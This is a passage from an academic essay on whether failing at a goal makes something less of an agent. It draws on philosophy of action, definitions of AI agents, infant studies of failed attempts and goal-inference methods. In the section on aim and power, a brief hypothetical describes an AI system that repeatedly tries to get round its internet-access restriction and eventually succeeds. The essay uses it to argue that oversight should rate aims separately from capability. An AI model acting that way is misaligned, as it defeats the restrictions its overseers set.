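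Shepherd also lets the standard of success vary. Suppose Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 by the strictest of these standards and 0.82 by the loosest, and we can learn something about how he throws from each number. On this approach, an agent can fail and still exercise a good deal of control. Becky wants to make a basketball shot that touches nothing but the net. The ball hits the rim and the backboard and drops in, so she hasn't done what she intended, but she plainly exercised some control over the shot. She would have exercised less if the ball had fallen an inch shorter and bounced out, and still less if it had missed everything.

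There may be no single figure for how much control a person has. An amateur darts player may do well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else. Shepherd would report both results, since averaging them would hide the reason for the difference. He also thinks control is more basic than ability, so having an ability might amount to having enough control across suitable circumstances.

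Even someone who succeeds only 4% of the time may owe her successes to more than luck. Shepherd first asks whether they come about differently from her failures. If a different grip produced the successes, we should consider the throws with that grip separately, and her control with it may be quite high. If there is no such difference, he counts both the successes and the failures as properly caused by her plan, and puts the successes down partly to luck. Sometimes the best a person can do is put herself in a position to succeed. This may be true of a player who sinks 1 free throw in 50. If her one hit came from the same kind of throw as her 49 misses, it is her doing to the same extent that they are.

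Frankie's case is a slight problem for this verdict. His home run also came from the same ugly swing as his misses, so he could count as another case of rare success. Shepherd can answer that Frankie's chances were far below 4%, but then a lucky exercise of control differs only in degree from no exercise of control worth mentioning.

### Adapting along the way

Mayr and Vetter complain that most accounts of ability cover the beginning and end of an action (whether a person would act if she intended to, and whether she would succeed) but neglect the middle. Someone giving a 45-minute talk watches the audience, notices that time is short and cuts a section. Her control over the talk lies partly in these adjustments, which she couldn't have settled in advance.

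They therefore treat an ability as an organised bundle of smaller powers. Some concern the task itself. An archer, for example, has to be able to take up a posture, nock the arrow and apply the right force. Others govern how she uses those powers, such as the powers to monitor her progress, restrain an impulse or stop partway. She exercises her ability to hit the target if she exercises enough of the powers in the bundle.

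This makes the idea of a poor exercise fairly definite. Anna used nearly all the relevant powers before the wind took her arrow, so she exercised her ability fully, although she failed. On another day she takes a sloppy shot, relying on ingrained movements and neglecting whatever needs attention. Mayr and Vetter say that she then exercises her ability "to some extent", even if she misses. Charlie, a professional archer, fools around with his bow, moves at random and happens to hit the target. He has all the powers but hardly uses them, so he hasn't exercised his ability, although he succeeded.

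Mayr and Vetter's account also offers a way to reconcile Heering with Jaster. They allow that each small power in the bundle may be one that a person exercises only by succeeding. The waiter who missed the cup still succeeded in gripping, tilting and levelling the pot. So Jaster can be right that every bungled action includes something done successfully, while Heering is right that the waiter's action as a whole was a failed exercise of the ability to pour.

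Carter's account has a consequence that Mayr and Vetter's avoids. Suppose that Carter can annoy his father by raising an eyebrow, and that he raises it at something on the news while his father is elsewhere. On his account, he has exercised his ability to annoy his father, because the same movement would have annoyed his father had he been there. Carter accepts this and says it sounds odd only because it is irrelevant to mention. Mayr and Vetter are unconvinced. A ball's roundness explains both why it rolls down a slope and why it would fit through a round hole, but rolling doesn't manifest its ability to fit through the hole. They argue that to exercise the ability to annoy his father, Carter would have to be doing something sensitive to his father's mood.

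They also think that Shepherd's measure is incomplete, because repeated success under changing conditions shows how well a person pursues one goal but not how well she fits it in with her others. A runner should pace the first lap of a race so that she has enough energy for the rest. A compulsive birdwatcher may be very good at adjusting how he looks for birds but unable to stop looking, even in a desert that has none. By contrast, the assistant that drops a train booking because it has forty other errands may be adapting well, even though the booking fails.

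A practical weakness of the account is that adaptation is hard to see when nothing requires it. Mayr and Vetter say that a person need only be ready to adjust, so if the wind never changes, an archer who is ready and one who isn't may shoot in the same way. To tell them apart, an onlooker would have to see what each does after a miss or a change in the wind. Mayr and Vetter also admit that there is no sharp line for how many of the powers are enough.

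### Slips

Anna's arrow missed because of the wind, but a slip can happen without anything outside the person going wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance. An assistant that looks up trains for Sunday because it misread the date has made a mistake in judgement. If it has the right train but presses "cancel" when it means to press "confirm", it has made a mistake in performance. Anscombe called mistakes in performance a rare exception and said little more about them.

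Amaya thinks these mistakes are common, and that philosophers overlook them because most of the mistakes philosophers discuss start from a false belief or a conflict of desires. He takes an example from Bratman, who wrote that if he forms an intention in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch, and nothing unexpected happens, he will normally just order one. Amaya describes two ways this can go wrong. In the first, you see a good deal on a meal with a soda and order that, because you never think of the milkshake again. In the second, you leave the office still thinking about a paper you are writing, and go out of habit to the salad bar where you usually eat. You remember the milkshake only after you have finished your salad.

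You didn't change your mind in either case, and there was nothing wrong with liking the deal or having a habit of eating salad. Amaya connects the two stories with work by the psychologists Donald Norman (1981) and James Reason (1984), who studied slips and lapses of attention in everyday life. In the first story you don't remember your intention at the right moment, and in the second you follow a routine while your attention is elsewhere.

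Amaya argues that such mistakes are poor exercises of agency itself. Someone who only forms sensible intentions is a good planner, but to be an agent she also has to remember her plans while busy with other things and act on them. If this ability is part of what makes people agents, then a person who forgets the milkshake has exercised her agency badly, and has not merely believed or wanted the wrong thing.

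One way to resist this is to trace the slip to a hidden attitude. Freud thought slips came from emotionally threatening motives that people keep out of sight. More recently, Roy Sorensen has argued that they come from "shallow" beliefs and desires that are at odds with a person's more reflective ones. On either view, the person did, in a way, act on what she wanted. Amaya objects that these explanations tend to fit the slip and nothing else. A sudden hidden desire for salad would explain the lunch, but so would your habit of going to the salad bar, which we already know about. The habit also fits with your having been lost in thought, and it explains why you ended up there and not at some other restaurant. Freud's critics likewise complained that the motives he proposed often showed up nowhere else in the person's life. By that standard, a hidden motive would be a good explanation if it did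 show up elsewhere, for instance in someone who forgets every dental appointment and no other kind.

Another way to resist is to put slips outside agency. Hilary Putnam compared slips of the tongue to accidents in the printing device of a computing machine, and Daniel Dennett called slips either malfunctions or results of bad design. The printer comparison doesn't fit the salad bar case, where you walked in, ordered, paid and ate competently and on purpose. Amaya suspects that philosophers like such views because they assume that every action must have the same kind of explanation, in terms of beliefs and desires that justify it. He thinks that habitual actions can instead be reasonable because the habit is sensible to have, and that they remain exercises of agency even when they result in slips.

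Pressing "cancel" may or may not have been an exercise of the assistant's ability to book a ticket, depending on what caused it. Suppose the assistant usually books with another railway, whose website has "confirm" where this one has "cancel", and its hand went there out of habit. Then it was exercising that ability badly. But if a cramp had jerked its hand onto the button, Putnam's printer would be the better comparison.

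## Views on which success is part of being an agent

Heering, Carter, and Mayr and Vetter all think a person can exercise an ability and still fail. They leave open whether she acts as fully when she fails as when she succeeds. Some philosophers think she may act less fully when she fails. Some definitions of AI agents also count success, or something close to it, as part of being an agent.

### Defective action

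The best-developed case in philosophy comes from constitutivism, the view that what an action is determines what a good action is. Christine Korsgaard defends a version of it in *Self-Constitution* (2009), partly by comparing actions with houses. A house is by its nature something that gives shelter, so anyone who builds one is trying to keep the rain out. If the roof leaks, she has built a bad house, and we need no further standard to judge it bad.

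*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, sets out her reasoning about action roughly as follows:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
2. To be the *cause* of the end, you have to take suitable means to it. Korsgaard calls this requirement efficacy.
3. For the cause to be *yourself*, your behaviour has to come from you, and not from some force at work in you. She calls this requirement autonomy.
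4. So anyone who tries to act is trying to meet both requirements, and if she falls short of either, what she does is defective as an action.

Nobody can avoid the requirements by refusing to act, because choosing not to act is itself an action.

One objection is that if efficacy and autonomy are part of what action is, behaviour that lacks them is not action at all, rather than defective action. Korsgaard replies that behaviour stops being action only when it fails to meet the requirements entirely, just as a house can get a good deal worse before it stops being a house. Davidson's climber is presumably an example of behaviour that isn't action. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, holds that an action has to issue from the person as a whole, whereas the climber's grip loosened because of his nerves.

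Korsgaard's view therefore bears both on whether an episode was an exercise of agency and on how fully it was one. The assistant that gave up on the railway's website at the first error message did act, but defectively, because it took poor means to getting a ticket. The case in which the train was full is harder to judge. The assistant took suitable means, which is all that efficacy requires in the argument above. But it didn't cause a booking, so if acting is literally making yourself the cause of your end, it fell short through no fault of its own. The first reading, which requires only suitable means, is more plausible, because the second implies that Davidson's queen would be less of an agent with stale poison than with fresh.

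Degrees of autonomy are more of a problem. Korsgaard argues that an agent has to choose among her desires by some general principle, because someone who just followed each desire in turn would be a "mere heap" of impulses. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* points out that this seems to leave no middle ground, since a person either acts on a principle or doesn't. Korsgaard responds that some principles unify a person better than others. The paper illustrates unity with the example of a country. If Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada has made the demand, but if a Canadian pundit demands it, he speaks only for himself. Similarly, when a person is badly unified, what one part of her does is less fully her own action.

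Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that people who do wrong are often very well organised, thinking carefully about strategy and carrying out long plans. Korsgaard, following Plato, can reply that the wrong law governs such people, as the love of honour or a tyrant's obsession may govern a city. But Pauer-Studer thinks Korsgaard can't consistently give this reply, because she also argues that an autonomous will is committed to the moral law. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, likewise argues that Korsgaard's theory doesn't account adequately for evil.

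This dispute is about wickedness, and wicked plans often succeed while decent ones fail, so Korsgaard's theory gives only limited support to the idea that failure reduces agency. It supports that idea when a failure comes from poor means or from disorder within the person, and even disorder doesn't clearly show that someone is less of an agent. The critical notice borrows an example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She has failed to do what she judged best, yet keeping the child seems to express who she is at least as well as signing would have.

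J. David Velleman also thinks that some actions are more fully actions than others, and calls the fullest kind "full-blooded". In a 1992 paper, he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. He finds himself answering more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened, weeks before, into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve sharpened his remarks. His attitudes caused his behaviour, which brought about the result they were directed at, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, not he. He describes the difficulty, in a phrase quoted in *Agency and Alienation*, as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

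Velleman, in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that all action has a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such. He proposes that this aim is, roughly, knowing what one is doing. By that standard the quarrel went badly even though it ended the friendship, while a golfer who misses a putt but knows exactly what he was doing has not failed as an agent. Someone who walks to the salad bar lost in thought does worse than the golfer. Velleman is asking whether an episode was a full-blooded action, and missing a target has little bearing on that.

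### Only what can go wrong has a standard

Failure can also be a reason to think that something *is* an agent. If a piece of fruit fell faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, the law would be false. But someone who drives down Route 66 on the left breaks American traffic law without making it false. In *The Error Condition*, Fix uses this contrast to introduce a principle that Douglas Lavin examined in 2004: something is a standard for a person's action only if she can err with respect to it.

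If this is right, a being that couldn't go wrong in acting would have no standards for its action. And anything that does go wrong by such a standard must be able to act, just as only something that can walk can trip.

When something fails, it matters whose standard it fails to meet. A stopped clock can fail to tell the time without being an agent, because the standard comes from the people who make and use clocks. Seeing that something missed a target is therefore not enough to infer that it was acting.

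The error condition also raises a problem for constitutivists, who hold that the capacity to act is partly the capacity to follow certain principles, such as taking sufficient means to one's ends. The condition requires that a person also be able to violate these principles. Lavin asks why acting should commit anyone to following the principles rather than violating them if both abilities are part of the capacity to act.

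Fix turns this into a dilemma. Suppose that complying with a principle and deviating from it are two different things people can do, like standing and sitting. If people have a separate capacity for each, they need to know which one to use. But they could comply with the answer or deviate from it, so the same question would come up again. If the capacity to act is instead a capacity for both, exercising it correctly would mean complying and deviating at once, which is impossible.

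Lavin's solution was to weaken the error condition so that some possible agent must be able to violate the principle, but not necessarily the person to whom it applies. This leaves room for a perfectly rational person who is subject to principles and never breaks them. Fix objects that Lavin has kept the real mistake, which is to treat violating a principle as something an agent does, whether that agent is this person or another possible one. In Fix's terms, all the existing versions of the condition treat error as a "perfection" of action, meaning a feature that contributes to doing what the capacity is a capacity to do.

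Fix proposes instead that error is an imperfection, something that can *happen* because of what a person can do. Someone who can walk can also trip, but tripping isn't a second skill. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle, who called being able to spell a competence and being able to misspell a liability. What counts as a mistake also depends on which capacity the person is using. Someone who gets 2 from 36 and 18 is wrong if she is adding but right if she is dividing. Under Fix's revised condition, a principle is a standard for a person's action only if an error with respect to it can happen in that action.

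This seems a clear improvement for ordinary blunders. It also lets Fix say that a perfectly rational human being can fail. He imagines a skilled builder of sandcastles who builds farther back than the water has ever reached. An unknown underwater volcano erupts, and a wave destroys the unfinished castle. Fix calls this an external imperfection, because it shows no defect in the builder's capacity. A walker's false step is an internal imperfection, because it shows that her capacity is not fully developed. In the story of the train ticket, the full train would be an external imperfection, and hitting "cancel" by mistake would be an internal one.

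Even so, the error condition doesn't refute Korsgaard's main claim. It implies that someone who fails by a standard of action is still an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. It doesn't imply that she is as much of an agent as she would have been had she succeeded. Fix is a constitutivist himself, and his main contribution here is to restrict which failures could count against a person's agency. Unlike the wave, the false step does count, but only as a sign of how well she has developed a capacity she certainly has.

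Fix defers discussion of deliberate violations, which don't fit his account easily. The clerk who leaves a ticket unbooked in protest isn't like someone who trips. Fix also holds that only organisms have capacities, while everything else has mere "vulnerabilities", such as a rock's liability to shatter. If so, a program that clicks "cancel" instead of "confirm" hasn't made an error in action, any more than a falling rock has. He barely defends this restriction. His test for whether an organism has a capacity for something is whether it can do that thing well or badly, and a chess program seems to pass it too.

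### Agency without an ideal

Korsgaard and Velleman each describe what it is to be fully an agent and understand lesser cases by comparison with that ideal. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) thinks philosophers should stop looking for such an ideal.

Agents stay on course despite interference, and Millgram calls this determination. If he kicks a ball across a parking lot towards his car, the wind may carry it off, or some children may pick it up. If he walks to the car, he leans into the wind, goes round the children and normally gets there. Interference also includes good reasons to do something else. A friend of his has decided to keep one day a week for gardening and running, but there is always a colleague who needs a class covered or a student who needs help. Her agency consists partly in sticking to her decision.

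Staying on course is itself a kind of success, so Millgram is closer to the success view than his complaint about ideals suggests. But he thinks what keeps people on course depends on their circumstances. Money removes obstacles in some places, but in others looking after it is an obstacle. When an army conscripts everyone who is fit, the sick can keep to their plans. The kind of planner Bratman describes does well where other people's plans are stable, but badly in a failed state or when he is so poor that every small unexpected expense upsets his plans. People who do more of whatever feels good can find new goals when their old ones stop mattering, but they are also prone to addiction.

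Perhaps an ideal agent would reorganise itself to suit each place. Millgram compares this to Woody Allen's character Zelig, who fits in anywhere and speaks languages he has never learned. No human could do that. Millgram also doubts that the ideal is well defined, and draws a parallel with research on how people with limited time and information make decisions. Early researchers treated rules of thumb, such as taking the first option that is good enough, as less demanding substitutes for maximising expected utility. But hardly anyone has preferences orderly enough for "maximising expected utility" to mean anything. The rules of thumb can still work well or badly even if there is no ideal to compare them with.

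If Millgram is right, how much of an agent someone is depends on her surroundings and on what she is trying to carry through. A planner who moves to a failed state would then become less of an agent, although nothing about her has changed. It seems more natural to say, with Fix, that she still has the capacity but her surroundings prevent her from using it successfully. Millgram's account is more plausible in the train ticket case. The assistant that stopped at the first error message lacked determination, whereas one that found the nine o'clock train full and then looked for a seat on the ten o'clock would have shown some, even if that train was also full.

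### What counts as an AI agent

Millgram notes that an agent used to be someone you sent to do things on your behalf. AI companies use the word in much the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent 2026), a survey of criteria and tests, quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It also quotes Anthropic's definition, which instead requires that a language model direct its own processes and use of tools and keep control over how it accomplishes tasks. A system that ran its own search for a train and found no seats would fit Anthropic's definition well, but it would fit OpenAI's only if it usually succeeded at its tasks.

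In a 2023 paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues defined agentic systems by their ability to take actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals" over a long period, without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance. A single failure doesn't rule a system out, since an action can contribute towards a goal that the system never reaches. But a system that tried hard for weeks and did so ineptly would not be very agentic by this definition.

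The agency page on the Alignment Forum (2011), a website for AI safety research, first defined agency as the ability to take actions that, according to one's own beliefs, would achieve one's goals. In 2020 its volunteer editors changed the definition to "effectively acting" to achieve one's goals. Davidson's traveller, who boards the plane to London, Ontario, acts with agency by the older definition but less clearly by the newer one.

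Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make efficacy one of four dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, goal complexity and generality. They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 according to how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who act on its output.

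| Where the system acts | Only observes | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Near-full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| In a mediated environment | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| In the physical world | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples, a system's efficacy grade depends on what it can affect, not on whether it succeeds. They credit AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with complete mastery of its small world, but give it only E.1. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because what it wrote could influence people, even though they had to check its facts. A self-driving Waymo car gets E.4, and would presumably keep that grade if it took its passengers to the wrong address, because it would still be moving through real traffic.

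In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, efficacy is causal power. One measure they suggest, empowerment, rates from 0 to 1 how far a system's actions can influence what it will later sense, without reference to any goal. They also describe efficacy as partly control over outcomes, which sounds more like success, but their grades of efficacy don't depend on whether the system was aiming at those outcomes.

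The other dimensions do depend on success. A system's grade for generality depends on how many kinds of task it can master, and its grade for goal complexity depends on how complicated a goal it can handle. Lassiter and Bent object, with some justification, that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define what it takes to master a task.

Efficacy in Dung's sense, by contrast, requires success. A powerful warehouse robot that keeps knocking over the shelves it should be stacking would have high efficacy for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel but low efficacy for Dung. Dung's example of a person with locked-in syndrome has no efficacy on his account, but she would have some by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, because other people can act on what she communicates. Dung uses efficacy only to judge how agentic something is, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use it to decide whether something is an agent at all, because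 they hold that a thing unable to influence its environment isn't one.

Lassiter and Bent sort their material under five dimensions of "agenticness", or degree of agency: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. They define goal-directed behaviour in one place as the ability to form, understand and *achieve* objectives, and in another as the ability to form, understand and *pursue* them. The tests they collect for it also differ in whether they require success. One measures the percentage of tasks a system completes. Another, by Chiappetta and Mahari, measures things such as whether a system keeps its goal when distracted and how long it persists, and a system could do well on both without reaching the goal.

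### Aim and power under one word

The best reason to count effectiveness as part of agency is practical, since people who write rules for AI need to know what a system can bring about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a program that recommends trades to an investor with one that makes trades worth millions by itself. The two might run on the same model and pursue the same goal, but a mistake by the second could cost a great deal before anyone noticed. A regulator who considered only the programs' goals would miss this difference, and might burden a harmless system or leave a dangerous one without safeguards.

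For this purpose it doesn't matter much whether the effects are intended. A clumsy system with access to a power station needs strict oversight because it is likely to fail. So the rules have to be based on how much power a system has. A definition that requires success at the system's own goals would leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

If effectiveness counts towards agency, one word covers both what a system aims at and what it can do. Suppose a company tests a system that keeps trying to get round a restriction on its internet access and fails every time. The system isn't very agentic under a definition that requires effective action. The company then gives it a better tool, and it gets through on the first attempt. Its agency seems to have increased sharply, although its aim hasn't changed. The earlier low rating would have reassured the company when it most needed to know about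 that aim.

Scoring a system's properties separately reduces the problem. Feng and colleagues, whose work Lassiter and Bent include, argue that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. They would measure autonomy by how much user involvement the system requires, so a very capable system that stops for approval at every step would score low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles likewise separate efficacy from goal complexity. But their scale for goal complexity measures how complicated a goal a system is able to pursue. A system could score high on that scale and still not be pursuing the user's goal at all when asked for a seat on the nine o'clock train.

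## Attributing a goal to something that misses it

To judge a system's aim separately from its power, an observer has to work out what the system is aiming at even when it fails. People do this with one another all the time. If a stranger jumps for a branch and misses, a passer-by usually knows that the stranger was trying to reach it. Psychologists have studied how early in life people start doing this, and AI researchers have tried to turn it into a calculation.

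### Infants and failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-old children with five toys they could not have seen before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard enough, and another was a nylon loop that fitted over a prong. Ten of the children watched an adult complete the action each toy was designed for. Ten others watched him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he dropped the loop to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. He didn't look disappointed or say anything about failing. Another ten saw him handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting anything, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

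The children who had seen only failures completed 4.0 of the five acts on average, and those who had seen the acts done properly completed 3.8. The other two groups averaged 1.2 and 1.0. The children who had seen only failures didn't seem to discover the acts by trial and error, since they took about five seconds per act, compared with four for those who had seen the acts done properly.

Meltzoff then repeated the dumbbell test with sixty more children. Half saw a person's hand slip off the toy, and half saw a mechanical device with pincers grip it, pull, and slip off in much the same way. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine. Meltzoff concludes that children of this age understand what people do, but not what things do, in terms of goals. He leaves open whether they attribute an intention to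 the adult's mind or just a goal to the action.

The figure for the machine is oddly low. In the earlier experiment, six of the twenty children (30%) who had seen nobody try to pull the dumbbell apart did so anyway. Perhaps the machine put children off pulling, although they watched it closely and none of them fussed. With so few children, the difference could also be chance.

The adult was also not really failing, because he made his hand slip on purpose. The children credited him with an aim he didn't have, like the spectators who think a bribed tennis player is trying to win.

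Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suspected that children could work out what to do from the toys themselves. A child who sees a loop land beside a prong might infer that the two go together, whatever the adult wanted. So they showed ten children the loop lying on the table, put up a screen, and then removed the screen to reveal the loop on the prong. These children completed 48% of the acts without having seen anyone attempt them. Children who saw failed attempts completed 54%, those who saw the full acts 76%, and those who saw the toys handled in irrelevant ways 25%. In another experiment, the adult held the loop still about a centimetre from the prong, and did something similar with the other toys. Children who saw this completed 48% of the acts, and those who saw failed attempts completed 44%.

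Huang and colleagues also recorded what each child did first. A child who has understood what the adult is trying to do should presumably do that first. But in the experiment with the screen, children began with the completed act only 32% of the time after watching failed attempts, compared with 60% after full demonstrations.

Meltzoff's basic result has held up fairly well. Huang and colleagues report that Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) repeated it with 18-month-olds, who completed 72% of the acts after watching failed attempts, although 12-month-olds seldom did. Its meaning is less certain. Groups of ten are too small to show that watching a failed attempt is no better than seeing the loop on the prong, and Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the machine, which is the hardest result for them to explain. But a toy that offers only one interesting action is a poor test of whether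 a child has understood someone's goal.

### Unwilling or unable

A better test is to keep the result the same and vary the goal. Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants. Sometimes the infant got no toy, either because the adult was unwilling to hand it over (she teased the infant with it, for instance, or kept it to play with) or because she was unable to (she dropped it, for instance). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling adult, and more often reached for the toy or looked away. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

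Chimpanzees seem to draw a similar distinction. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had a person fail to give chimpanzees food, again because the person was either unwilling or unable. Without any training for the test, the chimpanzees produced more behaviours in front of the unwilling person and left the testing station sooner.

In both studies, the infants and chimpanzees received nothing whether the person was unwilling or unable to give, so they can't have been responding only to the result. They could still have been responding to the movements, because people move differently when they tease than when they fumble. Behne and colleagues made this less likely by having the adult be unwilling in several ways and unable in several others, but by nine months an infant may have seen enough teasing and dropped toys to have learned the difference in movement.

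### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known account of when an observer is right to attribute a goal. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, 2021) describes his three "stances" for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what its parts will do under the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that each part does its job, as an engineer does when reading a circuit as a set of logic gates. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

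Dennett suggests moving to the intentional stance only if it makes predictions more accurate or easier to make. It usually does with people, because nobody can predict what a friend will do this evening from the state of her neurons. On his view, anything whose behavior we can predict well enough this way, even a thermostat, really does have beliefs and goals, whatever is going on inside it.

Shimi (2020) argues in *Focus* that a system can have a goal without being able to reach it, using an example from Go. Treating AlphaGo as a program that wants to win is useful because it lets us predict that it will beat almost anyone. AlphaGo would keep losing to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be strange to say that AlphaGo had stopped playing to win just because its opponent had changed.

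Dennett's account allows a player to have a goal and miss it, because the intentional stance predicts what the player will try, given its beliefs, and not whether the attempt will work. According to the *Literature Review*, bad and good chess players both have a goal but differ in their beliefs about the game.

This makes it easy to excuse failure. If a program puts its stones down at random, one could still say that it wants to win but has very strange beliefs about which moves are good. With strange enough beliefs, any behaviour fits any goal, so the goal no longer helps to predict behaviour. Shimi and his co-authors find general agreement that a system therefore needs some minimum of competence for its goal to show in its behaviour. Beyond that minimum, most of the writers they survey don't require a system to be able to reach its goal, but they expect a more goal-directed system to move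 towards it more efficiently.

Dennett doesn't say how bad a player can be before the stance stops being useful, or how to weigh an accurate prediction against an easy one. The *Literature Review* describes an attempt by Orseau, McGregor and Legg to make the comparison precise in small simulated worlds. They calculated whether a simple mechanical rule or the pursuit of a goal better explained a path. Their method classified running in circles as mechanical and going straight to a particular place as the work of an agent.

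### Focus

Shimi wanted a number for how hard a system is trying to reach a goal, as opposed to how good it is at reaching it, and called it focus. He starts from the system's policy, which is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action the system may take. One then calculates focus as follows:

1. Give a reward of 1 to every state of the world in which the goal is reached, and 0 to every other state.
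2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) could produce from these rewards. Include the clumsy ones from early in training.
3. Measure how far the system's own policy is from this collection. If a policy always does the same thing in the same situation, the distance can simply be the number of situations in which it chooses differently.
4. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

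The clumsy policies allow an agent to count as pursuing a goal it fails to reach. For example, a beginner at Go who plays like a half-trained program is fully focused on winning, even if she loses every game.

But training has to start from some policy, and these steps set no minimum length for the training. A program that passes on every turn could be the starting policy. Training it for no time leaves it unchanged, so it belongs in the collection. Its distance from the collection is then zero, and it counts as fully focused on winning. The same argument works for every policy and every goal.

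As a remedy, Shimi suggested requiring the program to train until it has updated its estimate of how good each state is at least once. He dropped this condition, and said he had no decent replacement, after readers pointed out that it is either too strict or too lenient. If the program has to visit every position in Go, it will be extremely strong by the time it finishes, so a beginner would no longer count as focused. If indirect updates count, as when one lesson changes a neural network's estimates for many positions, the program can meet the requirement after very little training.

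I doubt any minimum would have solved the problem, because training makes a program competent. Choosing how much training to require means choosing how badly something can play and still count as trying to win, which is what focus was supposed to determine.

A system can also score high on focus because the goal is vague. Every policy is fully focused on the goal of being in some state or other, and a system that only fetches bananas is fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi proposed giving less weight to goals that are easy to satisfy. One reader suggested testing the system in many environments, including a room with no bananas and a chessboard on which it could win in one move. A system that cared only about bananas would presumably not make the move. Shimi liked the idea but noted that focus on a broader goal would still be at least as high as focus on a narrower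 one contained in it.

### Planners who stop looking too soon

Eighteen-month-olds will offer help to an adult whose plan has just failed. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted machines to be able to do the same, which requires inferring a goal from a plan that didn't work.

One of their examples is a figure in a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The figure wants the blue gem. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and opens the first door on the way to the blue one. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't get the blue gem.

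An observer who assumes perfect planning can't explain this, because nobody who wanted the blue gem and planned perfectly would have wasted the key. Another common assumption, that people usually choose the best move but make random errors, doesn't fit very well either, because each of the figure's steps was a sensible part of a plan that didn't look far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore put the limitation in the planning. Their imaginary planner considers possible future states one at a time, and tends to pick those that seem easy to reach and close to the goal. When its search budget runs out, it follows its unfinished plan to a promising state and plans again from there. The budget is random. In their main tests, a stop signal had a 5% chance of occurring after each state, and the search ended at the second signal, after about 38 states on average.

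The observer then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability of the actions, given the goal

Suppose, for illustration, that all three gems are equally likely at first, and that planners with these limits would open that first door 30% of the time if they wanted the blue gem, 4% if they wanted the yellow one and 1% if they wanted the red one. The probability that the figure wants the blue gem is then 30/35, or about 86%. The figure's failure to reach the gem doesn't change this result, because the calculation uses only what planners with each goal tend to do.

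In practice there are too many possible plans to add up, so the program keeps a limited number of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the figure has gone beyond its end. Guesses lose weight when they don't match what the figure does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten routes through the maze, six of which included detours or failures. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed random errors in each move. In one route, the figure turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested to people that it wanted the blue gem. The random-error method still favoured the yellow gem, because it treated undoing the last few steps as a fairly ordinary error.

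In a larger set of maze runs, the program's first choice was right 74% of the time after it had seen a quarter of the route, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The rival method was right 44% of the time at that stage, even though it had seen the routes in advance. The rival method had caught up by the three-quarter mark, where it was right 80% of the time. On routes that five real people had taken, the new program was right 79% of the time at the three-quarter mark.

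It did much worse with planners who had little idea where to look. In a task of spelling one of five words with lettered blocks, it normally identified the goal correctly 87% of the time at the three-quarter mark. When the planners judged their progress only by counting how much of the goal was left to do, the figure fell to 43%. This fits the view that only behaviour with some minimum of competence reveals a goal.

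Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were concerned that the observer has to know how the agent plans (NeurIPS, 2020). They also noted that the method assumes a world without chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the fixed set of possible goals as a limitation.

As a member of the team explained in a comment on Shimi's post, the model does distinguish a planner that searches well but briefly from one that searches badly for a long time. The assistant that gave up on the railway's website at the first error message is like a planner with a tiny search budget. In principle, an observer could try to infer the budget as well as the goal, although many combinations of skill and budget would presumably produce the same short plan.

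A more basic limit is that an observer can use the method to find which goal on a list is most likely, but not whether the thing has a goal at all. If a ball rolled through the maze and happened to stop near the blue gem, the method would still divide 100% of the probability among the listed goals.

### Goal-directedness in bits

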